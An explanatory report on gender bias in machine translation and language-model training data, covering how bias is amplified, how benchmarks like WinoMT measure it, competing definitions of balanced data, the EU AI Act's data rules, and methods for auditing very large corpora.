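# Reducing gender bias in large translation and language-model training data: what scales and what does not

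## How gender enters translations and training data

Gender bias in machine translation and language models is a systematic tendency to assign, omit or describe genders in ways the source text does not justify. Much of it comes from the training text, where men and women appear in unequal numbers and in different roles. *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, 2025) describes an early workshop on the problem at Harvard University, to which Londa Schiebinger, a historian of science at Stanford University, invited Google and several language-processing experts. They said "We can fix that!" after listening for about twenty minutes.

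Spanish newspapers had interviewed Schiebinger in Madrid, and when she put the text through Google Translate, it repeatedly referred to her as "he", as Schiebinger (2014) recounted in the journal *Nature*. She attributed this to "he" being more common on the web than "she". Some years after the workshop, which took place in the summer of 2012, she said in Mètode's *Interview with Londa Schiebinger* that "The fix is still coming". Savoldi and colleagues later reviewed 133 papers on gender in automatic translation, published between 2016 and 2024. Fifty-one of them propose a way to reduce the bias, but the review found that none was clearly the best.

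### How languages mark gender

Part of the difficulty is that languages differ in how their grammar marks gender. *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026) follows a European Parliament report in sorting languages into three types. Genderless languages such as Finnish and Hungarian have no grammatical gender in their nouns or pronouns, and speakers express a person's gender with separate words (Finnish "poika", boy, and "tyttö", girl) or with an ending. Natural gender languages such as English and Swedish have mostly neutral nouns but gendered pronouns. In grammatical gender languages such as German, Italian and Russian, every noun has a gender, and other words in the sentence must agree with it.

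Languages differ in how much they reveal about a person's gender. Finnish "hän" means "he" or "she", so a Finnish speaker can talk about a doctor at length without revealing the doctor's gender. The English word "doctor" is also neutral, but the next pronoun usually reveals the gender unless the writer uses "they". German has two nouns, "Arzt" for a man and "Ärztin" for a woman, and the article and adjective change with them: "ein guter Arzt", "eine gute Ärztin". Even "I am happy" differs in Italian, where a man says "sono contento" and a woman says "sono contenta". Nouns for objects also have grammatical gender in German and Italian, but only words for people matter here.

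Translations sometimes get gender wrong even when the source specifies it. Vanmassenhove (2024), in *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models*, gives the example "my husband is a kindergarten teacher", for which Google Translate produced the Dutch "kleuterjuf", a word for a female teacher. More often the source leaves the gender open, and then neither "Arzt" (German for a male doctor) nor "Ärztin" (a female doctor) is a mistake in any single sentence. In those cases, the bias appears only over many sentences, when the choices favor one gender.

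Translations can show gender bias in two ways. The first is the masculine default, which means choosing a masculine form when the gender is unknown or when the text shows it to be feminine. German usage contributes to this because speakers commonly use the masculine plural "Ärzte" for a mixed group, so masculine forms are frequent in German text even where women are among the people meant. The second is stereotyping. When Savoldi and colleagues gave DeepL and Google Translate two Finnish sentences in February 2025, both beginning with the gender-neutral pronoun "hän", the doctor became "he" and the nurse "she". Vanmassenhove gives more examples from Hungarian, which also has a single pronoun for "he" and "she". In Google Translate's English, she is beautiful, sews, cooks and raises a child, while he is clever, reads, does research and makes a lot of money. A system that simply favoured the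 more common pronoun would have used "he" in every sentence.

In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) found that newer systems still systematically prefer masculine forms when translating from Basque, which is genderless, into Spanish and French. They adapted an existing English set of test sentences about people's occupations to Basque, using a language model for the first draft, then corrected it and removed duplicates, which left 1,827 sentences. The systems they tested included Google Translate and three general-purpose language models from 2025: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

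### How the two kinds of model learn

A neural translation system learns from a parallel corpus, a collection of sentences paired with their translations. Developers often start from public records. One popular corpus, Europarl, holds the proceedings of the European Parliament, and Vanmassenhove reports that men outnumber women among its speakers by two to one. The software cuts each sentence into words and word fragments. One half of the network, the encoder, turns the source sentence into a set of numbers. The other half, the decoder, uses those numbers to predict the translation one piece at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every piece in its vocabulary. Training compares these probabilities with what the human translator wrote. The penalty for a sentence is the sum, over all its pieces, of

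−log p(piece | source sentence, pieces so far)

and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights, over millions of sentence pairs, to make that penalty smaller. Nothing in the formula refers to gender. A wrong "Arzt" costs what any other wrong word costs.

Large language models learn mostly from text in one language at a time, without paired translations. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text from everything before it. Savoldi and colleagues cite reports that about 95% of the data for Llama 3, a model from Meta, was English. In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of instructions and good answers, and often on people's preferences between answers, so that it responds to requests instead of merely continuing the text. Translation is one of many such requests. Savoldi and colleagues report that a typical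 translation system can process 512 pieces of text at once, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, can process up to two million. A language model can therefore use a pronoun three pages earlier to identify a doctor's gender, though it may not do so.

Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) followed one model through these stages in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*. They took English test sentences about people at work, replaced "he" and "she" with "they" so that nothing indicated gender, and had the model translate them into Italian. Llama 2, the pretrained starting point, used masculine forms in 85.3% of the cases where the researchers' software could detect a gender. The figure was 85.6% for a second version, with additional pretraining on single-language and parallel text, and 75.2% for a third, which had also gone through post-training on translation instructions.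 All three models have seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the exact figures are weak evidence about the largest models. But the comparison holds size and design constant, and the additional pretraining did not reduce the masculine default.

### Why the output can be more skewed than the data

Many models are more biased than their training text, which would not happen if they merely copied the proportions in it. A small calculation shows one reason.

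Suppose a parallel corpus contains 1,000 sentence pairs in which the English doesn't indicate the gender of "doctor", and the translators wrote "Arzt" in 750 of them and "Ärztin" in 250. If nothing else in the sentences separates the two groups, the training penalty is smallest when the system gives "Arzt" a probability of 0.75, which matches the corpus. But a translation has to use one word or the other, and translation software normally outputs the more likely one. It therefore writes "Arzt" in all 1,000 sentences, so the output is 100% masculine even though the training examples were 75% masculine.

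Scoring by accuracy rewards always choosing the more common form. If the system always writes "Arzt", it agrees with the human translator 75% of the time. If it wrote "Ärztin" at random in a quarter of cases, to match the corpus, it would agree only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

Language models often draw the next word at random according to its probability, which at the standard setting would keep the ratio at 75 to 25. For translation, users tend to reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to one. Rescigno and colleagues translated with a language model at a temperature of 0.2, which raises each probability to the fifth power. If the masculine form had a probability of 0.75 and the only alternative had 0.25, the masculine form would appear 99.6% of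 the time at that temperature.

Real sentences contain other clues, so the effect is rarely this complete. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured it in software that labels photographs. For each activity, they computed the share of pictures whose main figure was a woman or a man, both in the training data and in the software's labels, and called the increase bias amplification. Women made up 67% of the people cooking in the training pictures and 84% in the labels. The increase averaged 5 percentage points across all activities and 7.2 points for those that leaned at least 70% towards one gender.

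Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam (2021), in *Machine Translationese*, trained three types of translation system on about 1.5 million English–French pairs from Europarl and had each one translate the English side of its own training data. This should have been an easy test, since the systems had already seen every sentence with its correct translation. The feminine "présidente" occurs 1,490 times in the human French. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current systems, produced it 617 times, an older neural design 291 times, and a pre-neural statistical system 496 times. The feminine plural "présidentes" occurs eight times in the corpus but never in the output of either neural system. These raw counts do not distinguish feminine forms that became masculine from those replaced by other wording. However, the data cannot be the whole explanation, because three systems trained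 on identical data lost very different amounts.

### Three places to intervene

Vanmassenhove groups the remedies by whether they change the data before training, the model itself, or the output after it is generated.

In the doctor example, a developer working on the data might delete 500 of the masculine pairs, repeat the feminine ones until there are 750 of each, or write feminine versions of the masculine sentences. A developer working on the model might leave the corpus unchanged and train the finished system further on a small set of sentences in which male and female doctors are equally common. Someone who cannot change either, perhaps because another company owns the system, can pass the German text through a second program that turns "der Arzt" into "die Ärztin", or show the user both forms.

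The first approach, balancing the data, is limited when a system always outputs the likelier form. A corpus with 510 masculine and 490 feminine examples is nearly balanced, yet such a system would still write "Arzt" every time. Vanmassenhove makes the related point that balanced data cannot lead a system to offer several correct translations when it is built to give one. She thinks balance might help with sentences like the one about the husband, which indicate the gender. A method's success therefore depends on which of the two problems it is meant to solve, and researchers disagree about what an unbiased answer to an ambiguous sentence would be.

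### The yardsticks

Most experiments in this field report results on one test, WinoMT. Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, built it from two existing sets of English sentences. It has 3,888 sentences, each with two people identified by occupation and a pronoun that refers to one of them. The test checks whether the translation gives that person the gender stated in the source. The pronoun is masculine in 1,826 sentences, feminine in 1,822 and neutral in 240.

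One of the sentences reads: "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation." "Her" refers to the doctor, so the correct answer is feminine. Scoring a Spanish translation takes four steps:

1. The system under test translates the sentence.
2. An alignment program matches the English words to the Spanish ones and finds the counterpart of "the doctor".
3. A grammar analyser reads the gender of that counterpart from its article and ending.
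4. The scoring program compares the result with the correct answer.

The feminine "la doctora" counts as right and the masculine "el doctor" as wrong, regardless of the rest of the sentence. The translation of "nurse" isn't scored, because the English doesn't state the nurse's gender. To check the automatic scoring, Stanovsky and colleagues had native speakers judge samples from every system and language. The scores matched their judgments 87% of the time, close to the 90% rate at which the speakers agreed with each other.

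*Accuracy* is the percentage of sentences with the right gender. Two other measures, ΔG and ΔS, show where the errors fall. Both use F1, which for feminine forms combines the share of the system's feminine forms that are correct with the share of feminine cases it identified. ΔG is the F1 score for masculine cases minus the score for feminine ones. ΔS is the score for stereotypical cases, such as a female nurse, minus the score for non-stereotypical ones, such as the female doctor above, with stereotypes based on US labour statistics. Some later studies compute ΔS from accuracy instead, so its values are not always comparable across papers. Both gaps should be close to zero. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) notes that a large negative value is as undesirable as a large positive one, because it means the system leans towards women or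 against the stereotype.

Many papers also give the ratio of masculine to feminine outputs. A ratio of 3:1 means the system translated three people as masculine for every one it translated as feminine, whereas WinoMT itself is almost exactly 1:1.

Each of these numbers can mislead when read alone. The table compares three of the 2019 results from Stanovsky and colleagues with a hypothetical system that translates everybody as masculine.

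| System and target language | Accuracy (%) | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary system, always masculine | 47 | about 64 | 0 |
| SYSTRAN, Arabic | 47.0 | 49.4 | 5.3 |
| Google Translate, Spanish | 53.1 | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Microsoft Translator, German | 74.1 | 0.0 | 30.2 |

The imaginary system has a perfect ΔS because it mistranslates female nurses and female doctors alike. SYSTRAN's Arabic comes close to that pattern, so its low ΔS doesn't count in its favor. Microsoft's German has the best accuracy of the four and no gap between men and women, yet it scored 30 points worse when a person's job went against the stereotype.

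The table also gives a baseline for judging newer results. In the Italian experiments of Manna and colleagues, Llama 2 got 48.9% of WinoMT right, barely more than the 47% it would get by always using masculine forms. It was right for 80.8% of the men and 23.3% of the women. The post-trained version got 58.6% right overall, as accuracy rose to 52.0% for women but fell to 72.9% for men.

WinoMT doesn't measure the quality of the rest of a translation, so researchers also use BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely a machine translation matches a human reference translation, based on the words and short word sequences the two share. Even good translations score far below 100, because two competent translators rarely choose the same words; the Transformer that lost most of its "présidentes" scored 37.2 from English into French. WinoMT has no reference translations, so researchers have to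 compute BLEU on a separate test set, usually of ordinary news or parliamentary text. A wrong gender may change only two or three words in a long sentence, which barely affects the BLEU score. Researchers use BLEU in these experiments to detect the opposite failure, in which a system gets the doctor's gender right but translates everything else worse than before.

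## What unbiased training data would mean

Balancing a corpus requires deciding what the result should look like. "Unbiased data" can mean quite different things, and a method that achieves one of them may miss another. In *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Stańczak and Augenstein (2021) reviewed 304 papers and concluded that many use a definition of gender bias that covers only one of the ways it appears in language.

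### Three targets

The simplest target is parity: men and women appear equally often. A second is a population match, in which the share of women among the doctors in the text equals their share among real doctors. The third is independence, meaning that a person's role carries no information about gender. In symbols,

P(feminine | doctor) = P(feminine | nurse) = P(feminine)

where P(feminine | doctor) is the share of mentions of doctors that are feminine, and P(feminine) is the share across all roles.

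Parity and independence are easy to confuse. A corpus with 1,000 male doctors and 1,000 female nurses has parity overall, but occupation fully predicts gender. If women make up 30% of each occupation in a corpus, gender and occupation are independent, but men outnumber women by more than two to one. To meet both criteria, a corpus needs equal numbers of men and women within every occupation.

The German words for "doctor" show how far real text is from any of these. One English–German training corpus contains 17.2 million sentence pairs from sources ranging from web pages to Bible translations. In a 5% sample of it, the masculine "Arzt" is 38 times as common as the feminine "Ärztin", although women made up 45.5% of Germany's doctors in 2014.

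| Per 1,000 mentions of a doctor | Masculine | Feminine |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus as it stands | 974 | 26 |
| Parity | 500 | 500 |
| Match with the 2014 workforce | 545 | 455 |
| Independence, if 30% of all people in the corpus are women | 700 | 300 |

For doctors, it hardly matters whether the developer aims for parity or for the workforce's gender split, since both require a feminine share nearly 20 times the present one. For other jobs, the choice matters a great deal. *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Prates, Avelar and Lamb, 2018) includes US statistics showing that women hold 3.0% of jobs in construction and extraction and 87.1% in healthcare support. A workforce target would therefore call for 30 women per 1,000 mentions of construction workers, while parity would call for 500. In healthcare support, parity would require raising the share of men well above the 12.9% they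 make up in the workforce.

Matching the data to a population also requires choosing which population and which date to use. German medical students were already 58% female in 2017/18, so the 2014 figure for doctors was likely to go out of date. It is also not obvious which country's doctors should count when a text comes from Austria, or which century's when it comes from the Bible.

### Masculine words that do not mean men

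Even the 974 to 26 ratio is uncertain, because "Arzt" does not always refer to a man. German speakers say "zum Arzt gehen" for going to the doctor, whatever the doctor's gender, and the plural "Ärzte" often includes women. In the same sample, the masculine words for teacher and salesperson also outnumber the feminine ones, although people typically associate both jobs with women. Generic use of the masculine probably explains much of this.

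If nine in ten of the masculine mentions of doctors are generic, only about 97 of the 974 refer to actual men, against 26 feminine mentions. Men would still make up 79% of the doctors whose gender the text indicates. Generic use could explain the whole gap between that figure and the workforce share only if about 97% of the masculine mentions were generic. That seems high, but word counts alone can't rule it out, and automatically separating generic mentions from references to actual men is a measurement problem of its own.

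The developer also has to decide whether the target applies to generic mentions. Changing half of the generic "Ärzte" to the feminine "Ärztinnen" would improve the count but damage the translations, because "Ärztinnen" normally refers only to women, unlike the English "doctors". A German writer can name both groups ("Ärztinnen und Ärzte"), but this adds one feminine and one masculine mention and makes the sentence longer. Leaving the generic forms alone also has a drawback. Savoldi and colleagues cite research suggesting that generic masculine words can lead people to think of a man as the standard human being.

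### Whether a representative corpus is biased

Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, reject parity as the standard. They treat bias as a systematic departure from a benchmark, and argue that a departure from 50:50 may only reflect that most occupations are not evenly split between men and women. They apply the term "bias" only to translations that exaggerate the existing gender split in occupations.

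A stronger version of the argument, applied to training data, holds that a corpus that accurately records how German speakers write is an unbiased sample of German, so a developer who changes its proportions introduces a bias. The developer may have good reasons, as an employer may have for positive discrimination in hiring, but should not call the result neutral. On this view, people who object to sexist usage should persuade speakers to write differently instead of altering the record of what they wrote.

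An accurate sample of text can still be biased. Stańczak and Augenstein describe reporting bias, the tendency for the frequency of things in text to differ from their frequency in the world. The doctor figures may be an example, since a corpus can represent German writing faithfully but German medicine very badly. They also distinguish pre-existing bias, which enters a computer system from the society around it. An accurate sample will carry this bias because it is accurate.

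Training corpora are also unlikely to be representative samples of anyone's speech. Developers collect whatever text is available in both languages, so the same corpus can contain Bible verses and pornographic web pages. The mix does not match how any population of German speakers talks. Leaving such a corpus unaltered does not preserve a true picture of the language, because the choice of sources has already shaped the data.

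The most serious reply is that a translation system serves a different purpose from a record of usage. A linguist studying German should want the 38:1 ratio left as it is, but a translation system uses that ratio to guess the gender of particular people. When it refers to a female doctor as "der Arzt", the accuracy of the statistics doesn't help her. Some defenders of correction add that using less biased software would lead people to write in a less biased way, but the evidence for that is thin and the case for correction doesn't need it. The representativeness argument shows that correcting a corpus is a decision about how the system should behave, but it gives no reason against making that decision.

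### Comparing translations with the workforce

Prates and colleagues assumed that a translation tool may depart from a 50:50 split between men and women but should not exaggerate the real division of jobs. To test whether Google Translate met this weaker standard, they put 1,019 occupations into simple sentences such as "he/she is an engineer" in 12 languages, most of which have a single pronoun for "he" and "she". They translated the sentences into English in April 2018.

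The English translations used "she" in 11.76% of cases and "he" in 58.93%. About 16% had a neutral pronoun, and in the rest the researchers could not identify one. Women made up an average of 35.94% of workers across the same occupations. Comparing this with the 11.76% somewhat overstates the gap, because the neutral and unidentified cases lower the percentage for "she". Among translations with either "he" or "she", 16.6% used "she", which is still less than half of women's share of the workforce.

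The table recalculates some of their job categories in the same way.

| US job category | Women in the workforce (%) | "She" as a share of "he" and "she" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 75.0 | 30.5 |
| Education, training and library | 73.0 | 30.7 |
| Management | 39.8 | 14.4 |
| Computer and mathematical | 25.5 | 5.9 |
| Construction and extraction | 3.0 | 12.2 |

Workforce figures cannot explain the masculine default in healthcare or teaching. In construction, the system used "she" at a higher rate than women's share of the workforce, so a developer who took the workforce target literally would have to make it use "she" less often. The results also varied widely by language, with "she" appearing in about 34% of translations from Finnish and Hungarian, close to the workforce average, but in under 4% of those from Malay.

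These numbers come from a 2018 system. Google began offering both a feminine and a masculine translation for some sentences that December, but the masculine preference has lasted, as tests on Basque by Murillo and colleagues showed. When some language models write about people at work, they now depict a larger share of women than workforce figures show.

Farkas and Németh noticed a difficulty with comparisons of this kind. If a system always gives the same answer for the same sentence, it cannot match a workforce that is 60% female. It has to write "she" every time and misrepresent 40% of the workers, or write "he" and misrepresent 60%. They therefore compared Google Translate with the best result that such a system could achieve:

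B = (E − E₀) / E₀

Here E is the percentage of workers whom the chosen pronoun misrepresents, and E₀ is the lowest possible percentage. In the example, "she" gives B = 0 and "he" gives B = (60 − 40) / 40 = 0.5. Women are 73% of Hungary's statisticians, and Google Translate used "he" for the occupation, so B was (73 − 27) / 27, or about 1.7.

They translated 742 occupations from Hungarian into English in April 2020. Measured against the Hungarian census, the system chose the wrong pronoun for 35% of the occupations, including 67% of the mostly female ones and 14% of the mostly male ones. Measured against US workforce statistics, the overall error was 44%. They also asked 1,000 Hungarians how masculine or feminine they considered 100 selected occupations, and the error measured against those answers was 20%.

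The same translations therefore look more or less biased depending on the benchmark, although the three figures cover different sets of occupations and are not strictly comparable. The good match with public opinion does not show that the system is unbiased. Only 20% of the respondents said they had judged a job by the proportion of men and women in it, and many relied on the personality or physical strength they thought the work required, so a corpus adjusted to match their answers would reproduce these stereotypes.

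Because only 45.5% of German doctors are women, the best single answer under the formula is masculine, and a system that calls every doctor "Arzt" gets a perfect score of zero. Even a corpus that matched the workforce target exactly would tend to produce such a system, because systems usually choose the more likely word.

### What a correct count leaves out

Parity does not measure how the text portrays people. Stańczak and Augenstein list under-representation and stereotyping as separate harms, and correcting one can leave the other in place. In the English half of the sample with the 38:1 ratio, the words that typically describe "girl" include "young", "naked", "beautiful" and "hot". "Woman" tends to occur near "violence" and "children", while "man" often occurs near "God". If a developer repeated the sentences about women and girls until the totals were equal, the stereotyped descriptions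 would be repeated too.

Savoldi and colleagues give an example of bias that remains when women and men appear equally often. The Italian sentences "È una professoressa" and "È un professore" differ only in gender, but a translation can turn them into "She is a teacher" and "He is a professor". Prates and colleagues found similar differences for adjectives. "Guilty" was translated with "he" in 73% of cases and never with "she", whereas "shy" was more often feminine than masculine. These percentages are rough because there were only about a dozen sentences per adjective.

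Extending independence from jobs to descriptions would address this, but some words should stay linked to gender. "Father" and "pregnant" carry information about gender, and a system that hadn't learned those links would translate worse. Other cases are harder. Some of the sentences linking "woman" with "violence" may come from reports of violence against women, and removing the link would make the corpus a less accurate record of a real problem. A developer who aims at independence therefore needs a list of the associations to break and a justification for each.

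All three targets, as researchers usually apply them, also divide people into men and women. A dataset with 500 mentions of men and 500 of women has none of non-binary people, so a system trained on it gets no examples of how to refer to them. Stańczak and Augenstein warn that treating gender as binary can lead to misgendering (referring to people by a gender that isn't theirs) and to erasing non-binary identities.

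Adding a third number to the target, for non-binary people, is difficult. Official workforce tables typically give figures for men and women only. English has the singular "they", but a count of "they" mixes non-binary people with people whose gender the writer doesn't know. Many languages with grammatical gender have no widely accepted non-binary endings. Some Spanish speakers write "profesore" alongside "profesor" and "profesora", and some Italian speakers use the ending "-ə", but these forms are recent, so a corpus of parliamentary records or older web pages will contain few of them.

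Prates and colleagues mention the aim of keeping a translation neutral when the source is neutral, where the target language allows it, as English does. This avoids the question of what proportion of men and women would be right for those sentences, but it doesn't help with a German noun that has only a masculine and a feminine form.

### What official texts require

Policy documents have tended to demand unbiased data without choosing among these targets. An expert group advising the European Commission wrote in its 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that data may contain "socially constructed biases" and that developers must deal with them before training. In guidance published the same year, the UK government told designers to use only fair and equitable datasets. Prates and colleagues had already doubted that this was feasible for translation, since unbiased texts are probably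 scarce. They recommended removing the bias from the system after an initial round of training.

The EU has since turned part of this advice into law. The data-governance article of its AI Act (current wording on the European Commission's *Article 10* page) requires the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". Developers must also examine the data for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against any they find.

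Article 10 thus makes two demands that can conflict. Representativeness suggests matching the population, while countering discrimination might call for a higher share of women than the population has. Recital 67, an explanatory passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, states both demands without ranking them. Neither text sets a ratio. Article 10 requires attention to the assumptions about what the data are "supposed to measure and represent", so a developer should at least be able to explain why it aimed for 455 female doctors in 1,000 rather than 500.

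The article does not apply yet. Its original start date was 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Ordinary translation is not on the high-risk list, but a recruitment tool that translates applications might be covered.

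The amendment also moved the rules on using sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias out of Article 10 and into a new Article 4a. Developers of other systems and models may now use such data too, under strict conditions, but the EU expressly did not oblige them to look for bias. The permission matters less for gender than for ethnicity or health, because EU data-protection law does not class gender as sensitive data in itself.

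General-purpose models, including large language models, fall under separate rules, which began to apply on 2 August 2025 (European Commission, 2025). Annex XI of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to document how they obtained and selected their training data, along with their "methods to detect identifiable biases, where applicable". Article 10's standards for the data themselves do not apply to a general-purpose model as such. Once the high-risk rules apply, a company that builds a recruitment tool on a language model will need a written agreement requiring the model's supplier to provide the information necessary for compliance, but the supplier will not have to meet any particular ratio of women to men in its pretraining text.

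## Measuring gender in a corpus too large to read

A developer who has chosen a target next needs to know how far the corpus is from it, and reading the corpus is rarely an option. The English–German corpus in which "Arzt" outnumbers "Ärztin" by 38 to 1 contains about 34.5 million sentences, counting both languages. If an editor took five seconds to read and correct each one, working day and night, the job would take

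34,500,000 × 5 seconds = 172,500,000 seconds ≈ 5.5 years

Five seconds per sentence is optimistic, because the English sentences average 27 words and punctuation marks, and many people would need longer than that just to read one. Even at that speed, the total is about 48,000 hours, or a year's work for 26 full-time editors. A large company could afford that, but it would also have to make sure all 26 made consistent decisions.

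The same calculation gives a very different result for pretraining data. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a corpus that starts from about 155 million English web documents, or roughly 100 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). At 27 tokens per sentence, the same editor would need about 590 years for the English text alone. The builders then machine-translated it into 36 languages. If each translation is about as long as the original, the whole corpus would take more than 20,000 years. The real figures are somewhat lower because models split some words into several tokens, but the corpus would still be far too large to review by hand.

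Auditors therefore read a sample, let software do the counting, or combine the two. The precision of a random sample depends on its own size and hardly at all on the size of the corpus. If a share p comes from n independent mentions, its standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If 2.6% of the doctors mentioned in a random sample of 10,000 mentions are feminine, the standard error of that share is 0.16 percentage points, whether the corpus has a million sentences or a hundred billion. Sampling works badly for rare words, however. A random 5% sample of the Europarl sentence pairs that Vanmassenhove and colleagues used would have a 66% chance of missing all eight occurrences of the French "présidentes".

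### Word lists in 55 languages

The simplest software looks for words on a list. Muller, Alastruey and colleagues (2023), in *The GENDER-GAP Pipeline*, extended this method to 55 languages. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers took about 30 English nouns, roughly ten each for masculine ("man", "father"), feminine ("woman", "mother") and unspecified gender ("person", "parent"), in the singular and plural.
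2. Native speakers of the other languages translated the nouns, added inflected forms and put each one in the right class. Spanish "abuelos" can mean grandfathers or grandparents, so it went into both the masculine and the unspecified class.
3. A program splits the text into words.
4. The pipeline looks up each word and adds one to the count for its class. "My mother was a nurse" adds one to the feminine count, for "mother", and nothing for "nurse".
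5. It divides each count by the total number of words in the dataset.

The list covers only general words for people and family members because most languages have gendered versions of these, even languages without grammatical gender, such as Finnish and Turkish. The researchers ran the pipeline on two translation test sets, FLORES (based on Wikipedia) and NTREX (news), and on 100,000 documents per language from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training data.

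| Share of all words (%) | English, feminine | English, masculine | Average of languages, feminine | Average of languages, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES | 0.121 | 0.065 | 0.128 | 0.144 |
| NTREX | 0.166 | 0.203 | 0.180 | 0.224 |
| Common Crawl | 0.120 | 0.115 | 0.212 | 0.260 |

On average, masculine words made up 55% of the gendered matches in the web text. This imbalance is mild, and English had almost none. The results depended heavily on the kind of text. In the news set, 30 of 45 languages leaned masculine by more than the margin of error, but only 16 of 54 did so in all three datasets. Lithuanian leaned masculine in the news and feminine on the web, so a developer can't assume that a published figure for a language applies to a different corpus.

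Matching words without their context causes errors. Vietnamese "ba" means both "father" and "three", so the pipeline counts some mentions of the number as mentions of men. Such false matches may partly explain why Vietnamese had the highest share of texts with at least one match, up to 45.7%. In languages that build long words out of many parts, such as Zulu and Uzbek, the pipeline can miss words. Muller and colleagues warn against comparing percentages between languages, since the word lists and the ways of dividing text into words are not equivalent. Their "unspecified" class also does not distinguish non-binary people from people whose gender the writer left open.

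For translation, the biggest gap is that the list has no occupations or pronouns, so it would miss the 38:1 ratio for German doctors. It would also miss gender associations in words that don't refer to people. Guilbeault and Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, compared concreteness ratings for about 100,000 English words and phrases with the gender associations of the same terms in 12 language models. More abstract terms tended to have more masculine associations. The average correlation between masculinity and concreteness was weak (−0.17), but the pattern appeared in all 12 models and remained when the researchers excluded nouns for people and explicitly gendered words. Balancing the counts of "mother" and "father" would not remove such a pattern.

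The pipeline is more useful for comparing the two sides of a parallel corpus. In one English headline in NTREX, a shark injures a "13-year-old", who becomes a "niño" (boy) in the Spanish translation, so the masculine count rises from zero to one. A program can search millions of sentence pairs for such differences and pass them to a human reader. Some will be harmless. Lithuanian, for example, has no single word for "siblings" and uses "brothers and sisters" instead.

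### Grammar, translations and classifiers

A list of gendered words is sometimes not enough, as German pronouns show. "Sie" can mean "she", "her", "they", "them" or, capitalised, the formal "you". "Ihr" can mean "her", "their" or, capitalised, "your". A program that counted every "sie" as feminine would wrongly count some sentences about tables, governments or the reader as mentions of women.

The researchers who surveyed a 5% sample of the English–German corpus, about 870,000 sentences in each language, dealt with this using Sketch Engine, a search program for large text collections that labels each word with its part of speech and grammatical form. For "sie", they kept only cases labelled third-person singular feminine. For the possessives, they checked the paired English sentences and discarded every case not translated as "his" or "her".

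The paired sentences also showed why "Frau" appeared almost twice as often in the German as "woman" did in the English. "Frau" is also a title and the ordinary word for "wife", so its higher count does not necessarily mean that the German text mentions more women. Where the German had "Frau", the English had "woman" or "women" in only 26% of cases, "Mrs" or "Ms" in 27% and "wife" in 12%. Much of the rest came from phrases in which English drops the gender, such as "Frau Kommissarin", which becomes simply "Commissioner". Ambiguities of this kind are harder to resolve in single-language pretraining text, which has no translation for comparison.

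Sketch Engine can also list the words that most often accompany a noun, which is how the survey found the sexualised descriptions of "girl". These descriptions probably come from web pages in Common Crawl. The Bible translations surround "wife" with archaic vocabulary and "Sohn" (son) with religious words, and they add terms for women such as "Weib" and "Gebärerin" (a woman giving birth). A developer who knows where a pattern comes from can consider removing or reducing that source instead of editing individual sentences.

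When neither word forms nor grammar reveal gender, auditors can use a classifier, a model that reads a passage and assigns it a label. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) used a language model to label the main character in thousands of machine-written stories as "male", "female" or "none". Counting pronouns would not have worked, because 15.9% of the test stories were in the first person and contained no gendered pronouns. On 9,600 stories whose character had a known gender, the model chose the correct gender 90.5% of the time, the wrong gender 5.5% of the time and "none" in the rest.

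That error rate may be acceptable when men and women are about equally common, but it is far too high for a very uneven corpus. If a corpus has 974 masculine and 26 feminine mentions of doctors, and the classifier has the same error rate for both genders, it would label about 54 of the masculine mentions as feminine and correctly find 24 of the feminine ones. The audit would report 78 feminine mentions, three times the true number. An auditor can correct for this after measuring the error rate on a hand-labelled sample from the same corpus. Classifiers also need much more computing power per word than lists do, so they suit samples better than trillions of tokens.

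### What developers publish

Some developers of large models have published their own counts. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta reported that about 75% of the English documents in its pretraining data contained at least one pronoun from the groups "she", "he" and "they". Of these, 50.73% contained a "he" pronoun and 28.45% a "she" pronoun, a ratio of nearly 1.8 to 1. Meta wrote that the model might therefore learn less about contexts that mention "she" and produce "he" more often.

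Counts like these normally record only whether a document contains a word. *ROBBIE* (2023), which applied the method to public datasets, counts a document as female if "she", "her", "hers" or "herself" appears in it at least once. A biography with 200 uses of "he" and one "she" adds one to both the male and female totals. The ratio of male to female documents can differ greatly from the ratio of male to female pronouns, which is closer to what the model learns from.

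The result also depends on which words are counted. Of the documents in the same Llama 2 data that had any term from a list about gender and sex, 50.0% had "female" and 39.1% had "male". Meta's explanation is that writers may mention gender more often when the person is a woman. Those adjectives alone would suggest that women were over-represented. Muller and colleagues' family words suggest near-equality in English web text, and the pronouns suggest that men dominate.

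The Llama 2 report notes a comparable pronoun gap in the training data for PaLM, a 2022 Google model. Muller and colleagues list Google's report on its successor, PaLM 2, among the few that discuss how often gendered terms occur in pretraining data.

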